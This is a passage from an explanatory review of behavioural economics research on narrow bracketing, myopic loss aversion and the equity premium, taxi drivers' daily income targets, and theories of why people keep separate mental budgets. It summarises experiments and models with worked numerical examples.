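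A person who chooses A gives up $10 on average to avoid a risk, since B is worth $250 on average. When she chooses D, she accepts a risk of the same size and gets nothing for it, since C and D both cost $750 on average. If she chose B and C instead, she would face the same risk and keep the $10.

### Replications with real money

In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), Rabin and Weizsäcker reported a new version with real stakes. They ran it in London, mostly with students, and used pounds at a hundredth of the original amounts, so A was a sure gain of £2.40. Each participant received £22 for attending, and the experimenters added gains to this fee and subtracted losses from it. They emailed participants about the fee a day ahead so that people might already think of the £22 as theirs and feel losses as real.

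Of the 53 participants who played for real money, 28% chose A and D, the dominated pair. Another 45 saw the four combinations of outcomes already added up, and none of them chose A and D. Playing for real money seemed to matter little, since 34% of a group who made the same choices for a flat fee chose A and D, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rabin and Weizsäcker found a clearer effect when they multiplied the imaginary sums by 100, which raised the share choosing this pair to 54%.

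The 28% in London was lower than the 60% Tversky and Kahneman had found with small real stakes, but the other answers give little evidence that the London participants were better at combining the decisions. Only 11% of those playing for real money chose B and C, compared with 38% of those who saw the combined outcomes. The most popular pair was B and D, with 40%. Many participants apparently liked to gamble even when a sure gain was on offer, so they avoided A and D however they bracketed.

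Rabin and Weizsäcker also gave a representative sample of Americans the problem with its original dollar amounts. No money was at stake, and 66% chose A and D. They added three more problems, all with 50/50 gambles, and showed some respondents the combined outcomes for two of these.

| Problem | Dominated choice when decisions were separate | Dominated choice when outcomes were combined |
|---|---|---|
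| Original problem, real stakes, London | 28% | 0% |
| Original problem, imaginary stakes, US survey | 66% | 6% |
| Sure gain of $850 or sure loss of $650 against gambles | 40% | 3% |
| Refusing a gamble to lose $500 or win $600 | 50% | 29% |

In the problem in the last row, respondents chose whether to accept an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600. They also chose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or losing nothing. Someone who refuses the first gamble but accepts the second has an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even. Someone who accepts the first gamble and takes the sure loss has an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. It is puzzling that 29% preferred the worse combination even when they saw the two side by side.

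Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation. They suggest, without much confidence, that a loss of $1,000 may look even larger next to a gain of only $100. Narrow bracketing cannot be the reason for these respondents' choices, because the decisions were already combined for them. The 50% error rate when the decisions were separate therefore overstates narrow bracketing in this problem.

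To estimate how common narrow bracketing is, Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model to the survey answers. They assumed that everyone has the same attitude to gains and losses and chooses with some random error, but that some people bracket broadly and the rest narrowly. In the best-fitting model, people made 89% of decisions with narrow brackets and 11% with broad ones, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

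A simpler comparison avoids the unrealistic assumption that everyone has the same tastes. Two groups of respondents faced the same set of options, described in different ways. A broad bracketer would ignore the description, so the broad bracketers in both groups should have given the same mix of answers, none of them dominated. At most 33% of the answers fitted this pattern, and the share of broad bracketers could be lower because narrow bracketers could have given some of those answers too.

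Poor arithmetic does not seem to be the main reason people make dominated choices. Respondents who answered three mathematical questions correctly made somewhat fewer of them, but the difference could have been due to chance, and education made no significant difference. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that 21% of men and no women bracketed broadly, but Fallucchi and Kaufmann later found no difference between men and women in their own experiment, so the gap may not be general.

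### A test that narrow bracketing could fail

A dominated choice shows that a person is not bracketing broadly, but avoiding one reveals much less. A narrow bracketer who always avoids risk will choose A and C, and one who always seeks it will choose B and D. One who gambles for gains but plays safe with losses will choose B and C. Since narrow bracketing can also lead to A and D, no answer in the experiment could rule it out. The London experiment with real money therefore doesn't show how the 72% of participants who avoided the dominated choice bracketed.

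Ellis and Freeman get round this by giving people many options in each choice and repeating the same choice alongside different ones. In one round of their risk task, a participant divided 10 tokens between two assets. One paid $1 a token if a die came up 1, 2 or 3, and the other paid $1.20 a token if it came up 4, 5 or 6. In the same round, she divided 16 more tokens between two assets that each paid $1 a token, one on low rolls and the other on high rolls.

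A cautious broad bracketer puts all 10 tokens on the asset that pays $1.20 per token, which gives her $12 on a high roll. She then puts 14 of the other 16 tokens on a low roll and 2 on a high one, so she gets $14 on either roll. A narrow bracketer who splits the tokens equally in both decisions gets $13 on a low roll and $14 on a high one, so her choice is again dominated.

The choice over 10 tokens also appeared in one round by itself and in another paired with a different choice. A narrow bracketer should divide the tokens the same way every time. In Ellis and Freeman's 2020 draft, about three-quarters of participants in the risk task did so, to within one token, in any single comparison. Across all the comparisons combined, 44% did so with no more than one token of error in total.

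To test broad bracketing, Ellis and Freeman included a round with a single choice over 14 tokens, each of which paid $2 if the roll the participant picked for it came up. About two-thirds of participants split the tokens equally, which guaranteed them $14. They could also have guaranteed themselves $14 in the round with two choices, so a broad bracketer should have done so there too. Only 20% of participants passed this test, even allowing for an error of one token.

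The social task used the same numbers, but the money went to two anonymous people instead of depending on a die. The participants whom Ellis and Freeman classified as broad bracketers gave $14 of the $16 to one person and $2 to the other. In the accompanying choice, they gave $12 to the person who got $2, so both people received $14 in total. An observer who saw only the division of the $16 would wrongly conclude that the participants most careful about equality did not care about it.

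The shopping task removed uncertainty about tastes, because a known formula set the pay and participants had a table showing the pay for every possible basket. In rounds with only one shop, 91% of their purchases earned the most money possible, according to Ellis and Freeman's online appendix. So they understood the table, but made mistakes when they had to combine two shops. Participants whom Ellis and Freeman classified as narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less from the two-shop rounds than broad bracketers did.

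The published version, Ellis and Freeman's *Revealing choice bracketing* (2024), reports that 40–43% of participants in the three tasks were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing. The tests are demanding, though they allow for a few small errors. In the risk and social tasks, someone choosing at random would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the full test for narrow bracketing, so a pass rate of around 40% is impressive.

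Many of the others came closer to one kind of bracketing than to the rest. To classify them, Ellis and Freeman scored each model on how well it fitted a person's choices, with a penalty for allowing many different patterns. Without the penalty, partial-narrow bracketing would have an unfair advantage because it can fit a wider range of behaviour. On this measure, narrow bracketing best describes 74% of participants, broad bracketing 13% and intermediate cases 6%. The remaining 7% fit none of the models well.

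Few of the apparent narrow bracketers in these tasks could have been broad bracketers with a mild dislike of extremes. Broad bracketing required an all-or-nothing choice, such as putting all 10 tokens on one asset. To allow for such a dislike, Ellis and Freeman counted how many participants came within two tokens of the required extreme in both of the rounds with two choices. Only 10 of the 99 people in the risk task and 12 of the 102 in the social task did so, while random choices would have met this standard 19% of the time.

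People might also choose narrowly at the first shop and then adjust at the second. In the two-shop round described earlier, only 1 of the 50 participants who started at the shop with equal prices did this, as did 6 of the 51 who started at the other shop.

### A rule of thumb

Few people fell between narrow and broad bracketing, so Ellis and Freeman suggest that narrow bracketing may be a rule of thumb rather than a taste that varies in degree. Zhang (2021), in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk*, develops a formal model of this kind. The model relaxes the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble should not reverse a person's preference between them. Zhang's narrow bracketer obeys the axiom for each source of risk when the other is held fixed, but need not obey it for both together.

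She evaluates two risks by replacing each with its certainty equivalent, the sure sum she finds just as good, and then combining the two sums. With the square-root values used above, B is worth a sure gain of $62.50 to her and D a sure loss of $562.50. If she adds the sums, she gets −$322.50 for A and D and −$687.50 for B and C. A and D therefore seem $365 better, although they are $10 worse. Her mistake is to replace each gamble with a sure sum before looking at what the choices produce together.

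Zhang leaves out partial-narrow bracketing partly because so few of Ellis and Freeman's participants fitted it. Zhang's other reason is that it makes little sense as a shortcut. A partial-narrow bracketer has to work out the narrow value, the broad value and a weighted average of the two, which is more work than broad bracketing alone.

In the model, narrow bracketing is also distinct from correlation neglect, in which a person combines risks but wrongly treats them as unrelated. Correlation neglect cannot explain the choice of A and D over B and C, because each pair contains only one gamble and so has no correlation to overlook.

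### Whether narrow bracketing saves effort

A rule of thumb can be sensible if it saves enough trouble. Someone who dislikes working out the combined results of two gambles might reasonably accept losing a few pence to avoid the calculation. Fallucchi and Kaufmann tested this defence of narrow bracketing by making the calculation so easy that avoiding it would save almost no effort.

They recruited 929 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, to decode sequences of letters into numbers. Participants rated the work about 7.5 out of 10 for tedium. Fallucchi and Kaufmann then measured each person's reservation wage, the lowest extra payment for which she would decode 15 more sequences. Three of the groups faced these choices:

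| Options on offer | Required work and pay on top | Average reservation wage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 sequences for $6 in total, or 30 for more | None | $2.88 |
| No extra sequences for an extra $4, or 15 for more | 15 sequences and $2 | $2.07 |
| No extra sequences for an extra $4, or 15 for more | $2 but no sequences | $2.31 |

People who saw totals and people who saw extra work on top of required work had the same choice between decoding 15 sequences for $6 and decoding 30 for some larger sum. Broad bracketers would have asked for the same wage in both groups, but those who saw extra work asked for 28% less. Their wage was closer to that of people who had no required work, and the 24-cent gap between these two groups could have been due to chance. They seem to have priced the extra 15 sequences as if these were the first they would decode.

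All the information was on the page where people made their choice. To bracket broadly, a participant only had to calculate that 15 + 15 = 30 and, for an offer of $4.50, that $2 + $4.50 = $6.50. Fallucchi and Kaufmann conclude that narrow bracketing was a mistake here and that saving mental effort cannot justify it.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Fallucchi and Kaufmann dropped about a quarter of the answers because they were inconsistent, though such answers were about equally common in every group. For the larger workloads, the wage gap shrank to 29 cents, with participants who saw totals asking for $2.99 and those who saw extra work asking for $2.70. People without the additional required work asked for $2.74, which was not clearly different from $2.99 either. The larger workloads provide a weak test because narrow and broad bracketing predict such similar wages for them, so most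 of the evidence comes from the smaller ones.

Even so, the results make it hard to explain narrow bracketing by the effort of doing arithmetic. They provide less evidence about the effort of paying attention. A participant may not notice that the required work affects how tiring the extra work will be, and so may never think to add the two amounts, even if the sum would take only a second.

Reminders have not helped much so far, although we would expect them to. In a follow-up, Fallucchi and Kaufmann told some people that the extra sequences would come after the required ones. In one set of choices this raised the average wage from $2.70 to $2.96, a difference that was at best weakly significant. In online versions of their tasks, Ellis and Freeman urged people to "examine both parts" of a decision. More people did so, but not many more bracketed broadly.

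In one version of the online risk task, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen all the information they needed to bracket broadly. In the online shopping task, a similar share used a calculator to work out the pay for a basket available only by combining the two parts. These participants had at least begun to consider the choices together, so failing to notice the connection probably doesn't fully explain narrow bracketing.

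## Narrow framing of risk: how often the books are balanced

People also make connected choices one after another, as when an investor holds shares for thirty years or a taxi driver works five days a week. How often they add up their gains and losses can change what they choose, even when the gambles stay the same.

### One bet or two

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague turned the bet down because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, represent his feelings by counting each dollar gained as one unit and each dollar lost as 2.5.

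| What he judges | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One play | ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 | −25 |
| Two plays, separately | −25 − 25 | −50 |
| Two plays, together | ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 | +25 |

Two plays give him a 25% chance of winning $400, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. If he judges each play by itself, he has a 75% chance of feeling at least one loss. If he looks only at the total, a win and a loss together count as a gain of $100, and his chance of feeling a loss falls to 25%. Over 100 plays, the chance of an overall loss is less than 1 in 2,000.

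Benartzi and Thaler add that he would accept two bets only if he did not have to watch them being played. His choice depends on when he closes the account. If he closes it after seeing the first result and starts again from zero, the second bet is worth −25 to him, and he would rather stop. If he keeps the account open, he wants to play again whether he won or lost the first bet. After a win, stopping is worth 200 and playing again is worth 250. After a loss, stopping is worth −250 and playing again is worth −200.

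Samuelson thought his colleague was irrational and proved a theorem to that effect. It applies to anyone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series, from $10,000 poorer to $20,000 richer. Such a person would refuse the hundredth bet however the first 99 had turned out, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The theorem doesn't apply to someone who keeps one account open for the whole series, because he would refuse the bet only when he was close to his starting point.

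### Shares and bonds

From 1926 to the early 1990s, American shares returned about 7% a year after inflation, while Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government, returned less than 1%. Economists call the extra return on shares the equity premium. Shares are riskier, but in 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott calculated that investors would have to be implausibly cautious for risk to explain a premium this large. Someone that cautious would accept a certain $51,209 in place of an even chance of having $50,000 or $100,000 to spend. Someone with logarithmic utility, a degree of caution that economists consider more realistic, would want at least about $70,700.

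Benartzi and Thaler's explanation is myopic loss aversion, the combination of loss aversion with frequent evaluation. They distinguish an investor's planning horizon from her evaluation period, the length of time over which she adds up her returns. A woman saving to retire in 30 years has a long planning horizon, but if she feels a gain or a loss whenever she opens a quarterly statement, her evaluation period is three months.

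One of their examples is an asset with an average return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%. If returns are independent from year to year and lognormally distributed, the asset loses money in about 37% of years but only about 7% of 20-year periods. Someone who checks it every year therefore feels many losses that someone who checks only after 20 years would never notice.

To see how often investors would have to check for the premium to make sense, Benartzi and Thaler drew returns at random from the months between 1926 and 1990. They valued these with prospect theory, weighting losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Shares and five-year bonds were equally attractive to an investor with an evaluation period of 11 to 12 months. An investor who checked once a year would put about half her money in shares, which was also the most common split in a large pension scheme for American university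 staff. With less frequent checks, a smaller premium would be enough to make shares as attractive as bonds:

| Evaluation period | Equity premium needed |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.5% |
| 2 years | 4.65% |
| 5 years | 3.0% |
| 10 years | 2.0% |
| 20 years | 1.4% |

Benartzi and Thaler call the difference between the first and last figures, 5.1 percentage points a year, "the price of excessive vigilance".

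These calculations show that the explanation is possible but do not test it. Benartzi and Thaler calculated the evaluation period that would fit the premium, without observing how often anyone evaluated a portfolio. They then argued that a year is plausible because people file taxes and receive their fullest reports annually. The estimated period also depends somewhat on the model, falling to eight months in a simpler version without prospect theory's curved value function or its adjustment of probabilities.

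An explanation based on feelings is harder to apply to large institutions, which own much of the market. Benartzi and Thaler suggest that these institutions evaluate their investments over short periods because of the way people manage them. A company pension fund may last indefinitely, but its manager has to report on it regularly and expects to move to another job, so a bad year can hurt the manager even if it hardly matters to the fund.

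### Experiments on evaluation periods

In *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (1997), Gneezy and Potters varied the evaluation period directly. Participants received money in each of nine rounds and chose how much of it to bet. They had a one-third chance of winning two and a half times their stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. One group chose an amount and saw the result every round. The other group chose one amount for three rounds at a time, then saw those results together.

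A bet of 100 units gains about 17 on average, but has a two-in-three chance of losing money in any one round. Over a block of three rounds, the chance of a loss falls to 30%. For a person who weights losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains, the bet is worth −16.7 when judged over one round and +5.6 when judged over a block. Gneezy and Potters found that people who evaluated their returns more often took less risk, as myopic loss aversion predicts.

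The prediction is limited, because on this simple calculation only people who weight losses between 1.25 and 1.56 times as heavily as gains would refuse one round and accept three. More loss-averse people, including Samuelson's colleague, would refuse both. The experiment also changed two things at once, because the second group received results less often and had to commit to a bet for three rounds.

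Haigh and List reported in 2005 that professional traders showed myopic loss aversion more strongly than students did. *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (Larson, List and Metcalfe, 2016) reports a field experiment with professional traders in their normal work. Traders who received price information infrequently invested 33% more in risky assets and earned 53% higher profits than those who received it frequently.

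In 2017, a large study by John Beshears and colleagues cast doubt on the earlier experiments. They paid participants more than $200,000 in total and used less extreme gambles, with gains of 25% and losses of 10%. Participants also carried their winnings and losses forward, as real investors do. In one experiment, participants invested in real funds over a year, with a week between periods. Beshears and colleagues found no sign of myopic loss aversion under these conditions and concluded that the original result depended on the unusual all-or-nothing bet.

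Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, tested these changes separately on 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria. They registered their plans in advance and compared frequent with infrequent evaluation in six versions of the experiment. The effect sizes below are differences in average investment divided by the standard deviation between individuals.

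| Possible returns | Money available | Rounds | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| +250% or −100% | New sum each round | 9 | 0.45 |
| +230% or −90% | New sum each round | 9 | 0.36 |
| +25% or −10% | New sum each round | 9 | 0.27 |
| +25% or −10% | New sum each round | 30 | 0.29 |
| +25% or −10% | Carried forward | 9 | 0.28 |
| +25% or −10% | Carried forward | 30 | 0.42 |

In every version, people who evaluated less often invested more, and none of the six differences is likely to be due to chance. In the last and most realistic version, they put an extra 12 percentage points of their balance into the risky asset. The fifth version used the same returns and method of carrying money forward as Beshears and colleagues, so those features do not remove the effect, though they do seem to make it smaller in some cases. Schwaiger and colleagues argue that most earlier studies had too few participants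 to detect smaller effects reliably.

The basic experimental finding has therefore held up in a demanding retest. It is less clear how much evaluation periods matter over months or years. The students took about ten minutes and earned a median of €2.49, and no version of the experiment included the week-long delays that Beshears and colleagues used.

### Why loss aversion is not enough

Barberis, Huang and Thaler (2006) argue in *Individual Preferences, Monetary Gambles, and Stock Market Participation* that, once we account for the other risks a person faces, loss aversion has trouble explaining why they would refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100.

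Suppose a woman's job and house together are equally likely to leave her $10,000 better or worse off this year, and she weighs each dollar lost 2.5 times as heavily as a dollar gained. She is offered a bet with an equal chance of winning $110 or losing $100. By itself, the bet is worth −70 to her (½ × 110 − ½ × 250). If she combines it with her other risks, there are four equally likely results: gains of $10,110 and $9,900, and losses of $9,890 and $10,100. The bet adds $5 to her average gain in a good year and takes $5 off her average loss in a bad one. It is therefore worth +8.75 (½ × 5 + ½ × 12.5), and she should accept it.

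If a loss-averse person judges her gains and losses by their total for the year, her loss aversion counts against a small bet only when the bet could decide whether the year ends in a gain or a loss. A $100 bet will hardly ever do that if her other gains and losses run into thousands of dollars. A loss-averse person who refuses such a bet must therefore be judging it at least partly in isolation, which is narrow framing.

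*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to anyone who prefers more money to less. Suppose a person is offered an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, and take any level of wealth as a threshold. Winning lifts her to the threshold if she would otherwise have been up to $11 short of it. Losing drops her below it if she would otherwise have been less than $10 above it. If her other risks spread her possible wealth widely enough, she is about as likely to be just above the threshold as just below it. The $11 range below the threshold is wider than the $10 range above it, so the bet raises her chance of reaching the threshold. Because this is true of every threshold, her wealth with the bet first-order stochastically dominates her wealth without it, and no attitude to risk can justify refusing.

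How widely her wealth has to vary depends on the shape of its distribution, especially the likelihood of very large losses. For the $11 bet, Mu and colleagues show that a standard deviation of $200 is enough if her wealth follows a logistic distribution, which has somewhat thicker tails than a normal one. If her wealth is normally distributed with an average of $100,000 and cannot fall below zero, a standard deviation of $3,319 is enough. Someone with $100,000 in an American index fund faces a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year.

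Many people with far more money at risk elsewhere refuse a similar bet. Mu and colleagues cite a finding by Barberis and colleagues that, among clients of an American bank with median wealth above $10 million, 71% turned down a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. Some may have thought an imaginary bet not worth the bother, but studies with real payouts also suggest that people ignore their other money when judging a bet. In Denmark, Andersen and colleagues combined people's choices between lotteries with official records of their wealth and found that they judged the payoffs in isolation. *Asset Integration and Narrow Framing* (Yoo, 2025) replicates this result in a representative Dutch sample, for personal and household wealth, for income and for stakes of different sizes.

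The argument also changes the explanation of the equity premium. Share prices are only weakly correlated with most people's other risks, so a modest holding of shares should be attractive even to someone who is loss averse about total wealth. In *The Loss Aversion / Narrow Framing Approach to the Equity Premium Puzzle*, Barberis and Huang (2006) calculate how large a premium such a person could demand. To rule out absurd levels of caution, they assume that someone with $75,000 would pay no more than $15,000 to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing $25,000. Without narrow framing, the premium can't exceed 0.93%, even though she evaluates her wealth every year.

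If she also gets pleasure and pain directly from her shares, the premium can reach 4.63% while she would pay only $6,269 to avoid the large gamble. Barberis and Huang conclude that narrow framing matters more than the annual evaluation period. Benartzi and Thaler's investor already had a narrow frame, since she cared about her financial investments separately from her house and her earnings.

Even with narrow framing, the model does not easily explain the whole premium. Barberis and Huang add the condition that the same person would pay no more than $40 to avoid a small bet with an even chance of gaining or losing $250. This keeps the model's premium below 5%, though it can still be above 3%. Narrow framing may also help explain why only 28% of American households owned any shares in 1984. Even among those with more than $100,000 in liquid assets, fewer than half did.

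### Taxi drivers and daily targets

Workers can also evaluate their earnings too often. Suppose a taxi driver wants to make $200 a day. On a slow day he earns $20 an hour and works ten hours, and on a busy day he earns $25 an hour and goes home after eight. He makes $400 in 18 hours. If he had worked eight hours on the slow day and ten on the busy one, he would have made $410 in the same time.

In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), Camerer, Babcock and colleagues tested whether drivers work toward a daily earnings target. New York cabdrivers suited the test because they could choose their hours, and a busy morning made a busy afternoon more likely but had no bearing on the next day. The standard theory predicts that drivers will work longer when pay is temporarily high. In two of the three samples, they worked significantly less. Among inexperienced drivers the elasticity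 was about −1, meaning 10% higher hourly earnings went with roughly 10% fewer hours, as a fixed target would predict.

The economist Henry Farber disputed this in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005). Using new data, he found that drivers' decisions to end their shifts depended mainly on how many hours they had worked and only slightly on how much they had earned. He also objected to the 1997 study's measure of daily wages, which divided the day's income by the hours worked. If a driver records too many hours, the day appears to combine long hours with low pay. Such errors can make it look as if drivers work less when pay is high. Hourly earnings also change during a shift, so the day's average may differ from what a driver expects to earn per hour by continuing.

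The early studies relied on small numbers of handwritten trip sheets. For *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014), Farber obtained records of every taxi trip in New York from 2009 to 2013. The title refers to a popular theory that drivers go home early on wet days because high demand lets them reach their targets sooner. Farber found that drivers generally worked longer when earnings were higher, whether or not they could have expected the increase. Drivers differed a good deal, but few cut their hours sharply when earnings rose.

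Farber's results agree with the 1997 study on one point, that experience matters. New drivers who responded less to higher earnings were more likely to quit, and those who stayed quickly learned to work longer when earnings were higher. A daily target may therefore be a beginner's habit that costs drivers enough money for them to notice.

A target might also affect a driver only on some days. In Farber's model, a dollar earned below the target is worth more to the driver than a dollar earned above it. Suppose he weights a shortfall twice as heavily as an equal surplus, expects to earn $30 an hour, and would normally work 0.5% longer for each 1% rise in pay. If he earns between about $27 and $34 an hour, he stops as soon as he reaches his target, so he works less as his pay rises. Below $27, he quits before reaching the target because it would take too long, and above $34, he works past it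 because the pay is good enough. In both of these ranges, he works longer when his pay is higher, as the standard theory predicts.

The range matters less if drivers base their targets on what they expect to earn, as Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006. A driver who knows that Friday will be busy sets a higher target for Friday, so he has no reason to go home early. Only unexpected changes in wages can then produce target earning, and Farber estimates that these account for about an eighth of the variation in drivers' wages. Crawford and Meng used this idea in 2011 to reanalyse Farber's earlier data and concluded that drivers had targets for both income and hours.

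In a field experiment, Fehr and Goette raised bicycle messengers' rate of pay for a month. The messengers worked more over the month but did less on each day they worked. The first result fits the standard theory, and Fehr and Goette took the second as evidence of a daily reference point.

Recent earnings have some effect on when taxi drivers stop work, although larger datasets do not support the idea that drivers generally stop at a fixed daily income. In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021), Thakral and Tô found that New York drivers were more likely to stop after earning more than usual, and that money earned late in the shift had a much stronger effect than money earned earlier. If drivers treated money as interchangeable, it would not matter when they earned it. Thakral and Tô explain the pattern with an income target that adjusts during the day. After an unusually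 good morning, a driver gradually comes to expect more, so by the afternoon the extra money no longer feels like a reason to go home.

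## Why an agent would keep separate budgets

A category budget would be useless at best to a person who could think without effort and always kept to her plans. A limit on entertainment can only rule out combinations of purchases that a single budget would have allowed. Economists give two main explanations for why people set such limits anyway. One is that budgets reduce the thinking needed to make spending decisions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize, describes mental accounting as a way for people to overcome their cognitive limits by simplifying their finances. The other is self-control, since a person who expects to overspend may want to restrict her later choices.

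### When splitting the problem loses nothing

Even on a weekly shopping trip, a consumer could buy far too many combinations of goods to compare them all. In work published in 1957 and 1959, the economists Robert Strotz and Terence Gorman studied a shortcut called two-stage budgeting. The consumer first divides her income among broad groups, such as food and entertainment. She then decides how to spend each group's money by comparing only the goods in that group.

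The second stage does no harm if her preferences are weakly separable, meaning that the rate at which she would swap one good in a group for another does not depend on what she buys outside the group. For example, the number of films she would give up for a concert must not depend on how much bread she has. The condition fails if she counts restaurant dinners as food and likes to follow dinner with a film but not a concert.

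The first stage is harder because the right amount for entertainment depends on what the money will buy. If she would divide her entertainment money in the same proportions however much of it she had, she needs only one price index for the group, not every individual price.

Suppose her enjoyment of going out is √(films × concerts), and that a film costs £10 and a concert £40. She does best by spending half her entertainment money on each, so £80 buys four films and one concert and gives her 2 units of enjoyment, at £40 a unit. If the price of a concert falls to £10, the same £80 buys four of each and gives her 4 units, at £20 a unit. When she divides her income between food and entertainment, all she needs to know about films and concerts is this price per unit of enjoyment, £40 or £20. She buys the same things as someone who compared every combination.

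Narrow bracketers skip the first stage, so they can be sure of losing nothing only if every extra unit of a good adds the same utility. A consumer who budgets in two stages can avoid a loss even when each extra film adds less enjoyment than the last, because she already coordinated the groups when she set their budgets.

Kőszegi and Matějka (2020), in *Choice Simplification*, point out that the theory requires Gorman's consumer to know every group's price index and her own tastes with certainty. Pretnar, Olivola and Montgomery (2021), in *Two-stage Budgeting with Bounded Rationality*, add that it also assumes she can move money freely between groups and always spends exactly what she planned. If concerts became cheaper, she would revise all her budgets at once. Two-stage budgeting therefore shows that a person can sometimes split up her decisions safely, but it doesn't explain why she would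 stick to a £36 limit in a month with unusually good films.

### Costly attention

Kőszegi and Matějka explain separate budgets by assuming that it takes effort to find out what one wants. In their simplest example, a consumer chooses how much to spend on each of two goods but can learn only one fact about her tastes before choosing.

Suppose the goods are films and concerts, and she spends x on films and y on concerts, in tens of pounds. Her utility is

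(4 + a)x + (4 + b)y − x²/2 − y²/2 − xy/2 − (x + y).

Here a and b are this month's changes in her taste for films and for concerts. They are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The term xy/2 makes the goods substitutes, because the more films she sees, the less she gains from a concert. The last term is the cost of spending the money. She can learn a, b, the difference a − b or the sum a + b.

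| What she learns | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|
| Which of the two she likes more this month, and by how much (a − b) | 1.00 |
| Her taste for one of them (a or b) | 0.67 |
| Her taste for both together (a + b) | 0.33 |

She does best to learn whether she likes films or concerts more, because they are close substitutes and she can gain a lot by switching between them. Knowing that both are unusually good is less useful, because each film she adds makes the concerts less worthwhile. She therefore thinks only about how to split her spending, and spends £40 in total every month. If films are better than concerts by one unit, she spends £30 on films and £10 on concerts. In a month when both are better than usual by one unit, she would ideally spend £53, but she doesn't notice and still spends £40.

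A person can have a fixed entertainment budget without ever setting a rule. She could move money into entertainment at any time, but she keeps to the same total because she never asks whether it should change.

For complements, the order of the gains reverses. If the sign of xy/2 changes, so that each good makes the other more enjoyable, she gains most from learning whether she wants more of both. She then varies the total and always buys the two in equal amounts. Kőszegi and Matějka give the example of a car buyer who thinks about whether she wants an economy or a luxury car, without considering the engine, seats and sound system separately.

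They use the same reasoning to explain why many employees divide their retirement savings equally among whatever funds their employer offers. They also apply it to an experiment in which Itamar Simonson asked students to choose snacks for three classes. When students chose one snack at the start of each class, 9% picked three different snacks, but 64% did when they chose all three in advance. Students who chose in advance knew less about what they would feel like eating, so an even mix saved them from predicting it.

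The full model has many goods in nested categories, and goods in the same category are closer substitutes. A French dinner, for instance, is a better substitute for a Chinese dinner than for a film. As attention takes more effort, the consumer first fixes her total spending on the broadest category, then on narrower ones, and finally on each good. When attention takes less effort, she has a soft budget, with a total that varies less than it would if thinking took no effort.

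The model also covers whether people should set a budget in money or in quantities. When the price of concerts rises by about 10%, a person who always spends £40 a month on them buys 10% fewer, while a person who always goes twice a month buys the same number. For a single good, a money budget is therefore better if the person would ideally cut purchases by more than 5%, halfway between 0% and 10%. Kőszegi and Matějka expect people on low incomes to budget in money because they are more sensitive to prices. Someone short of time but not money may instead budget in quantities, such as two nights out a month.

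Some of the evidence on mental accounts is harder to fit into this model. The model treats all income as one pool, so it cannot explain why people spend a benefit on whatever its name suggests. It can explain why drivers switch to regular petrol when prices rise, but only if premium usually becomes more expensive relative to regular at those times. In Hastings and Shapiro's data, the relative price of premium was roughly unrelated to the overall price of petrol. Kőszegi and Matějka reply that drivers may be following a habit that works for other products, which is possible but difficult to test.

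### Choices made with different information

The consumer in that model makes all her choices with the same incomplete knowledge. In *A Theory of Narrow Thinking*, Lian (2020) proposes instead that people have different information in mind at each decision. A shopper in a supermarket sees the price of food but may not be thinking about the price of petrol, while at the petrol station she sees the price of petrol but may not be thinking about the price of food. Lian treats her as a team of selves who all want the same thing but cannot fully share what they know.

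Suppose a woman spends 30% of her income on food and 50% on other goods, and saves the remaining 20%. Her utility from x units of each good, and from x pounds of savings, is −1/x. The price of food then rises by 10%.

| How she responds to the higher food price | Approximate fall in the amount of food she buys |
|---|---|
| One budget, with every decision taking the new price into account | 6.5% |
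| Narrow thinking, with only the food shopper aware of the new price | 8% |
| A fixed food budget | 10% |

With one budget, she also cuts everything else by about 1.5% to help pay for the food. A narrow thinker doesn't make these cuts, because she isn't thinking about food when she buys other things. She covers the higher price by cutting only her food and her savings, so she buys less food than she would with one budget. This moves her food purchases 43% of the way towards those of someone with a fixed food budget, although she has no budget. If she saved only 10% of her income and spent the other 10% on non-food goods, she would cut her food by about 8.75%, which is 64% of the way.

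Lian predicts that people will behave most like budgeters if they save little, and in categories that take up a large share of their spending. The effect should be weaker for lasting price differences, which people have time to learn, and when people make several purchases together. Because one thing tends to remind people of similar things, they may treat goods with features in common as a single account.

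This explains behaviour that resembles budgeting, but many people also set real limits and count their purchases against them, which a narrow thinker would not do. Lian acknowledges that people sometimes bracket narrowly even when both decisions appear on the same page, and suggests that they may still think about each one separately or that the behaviour has another cause.

### Limits on computation

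Even someone with perfect information might be unable to work out the best combination. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) asks which choices a computer could make in a reasonable time. In computer science, a problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its description.

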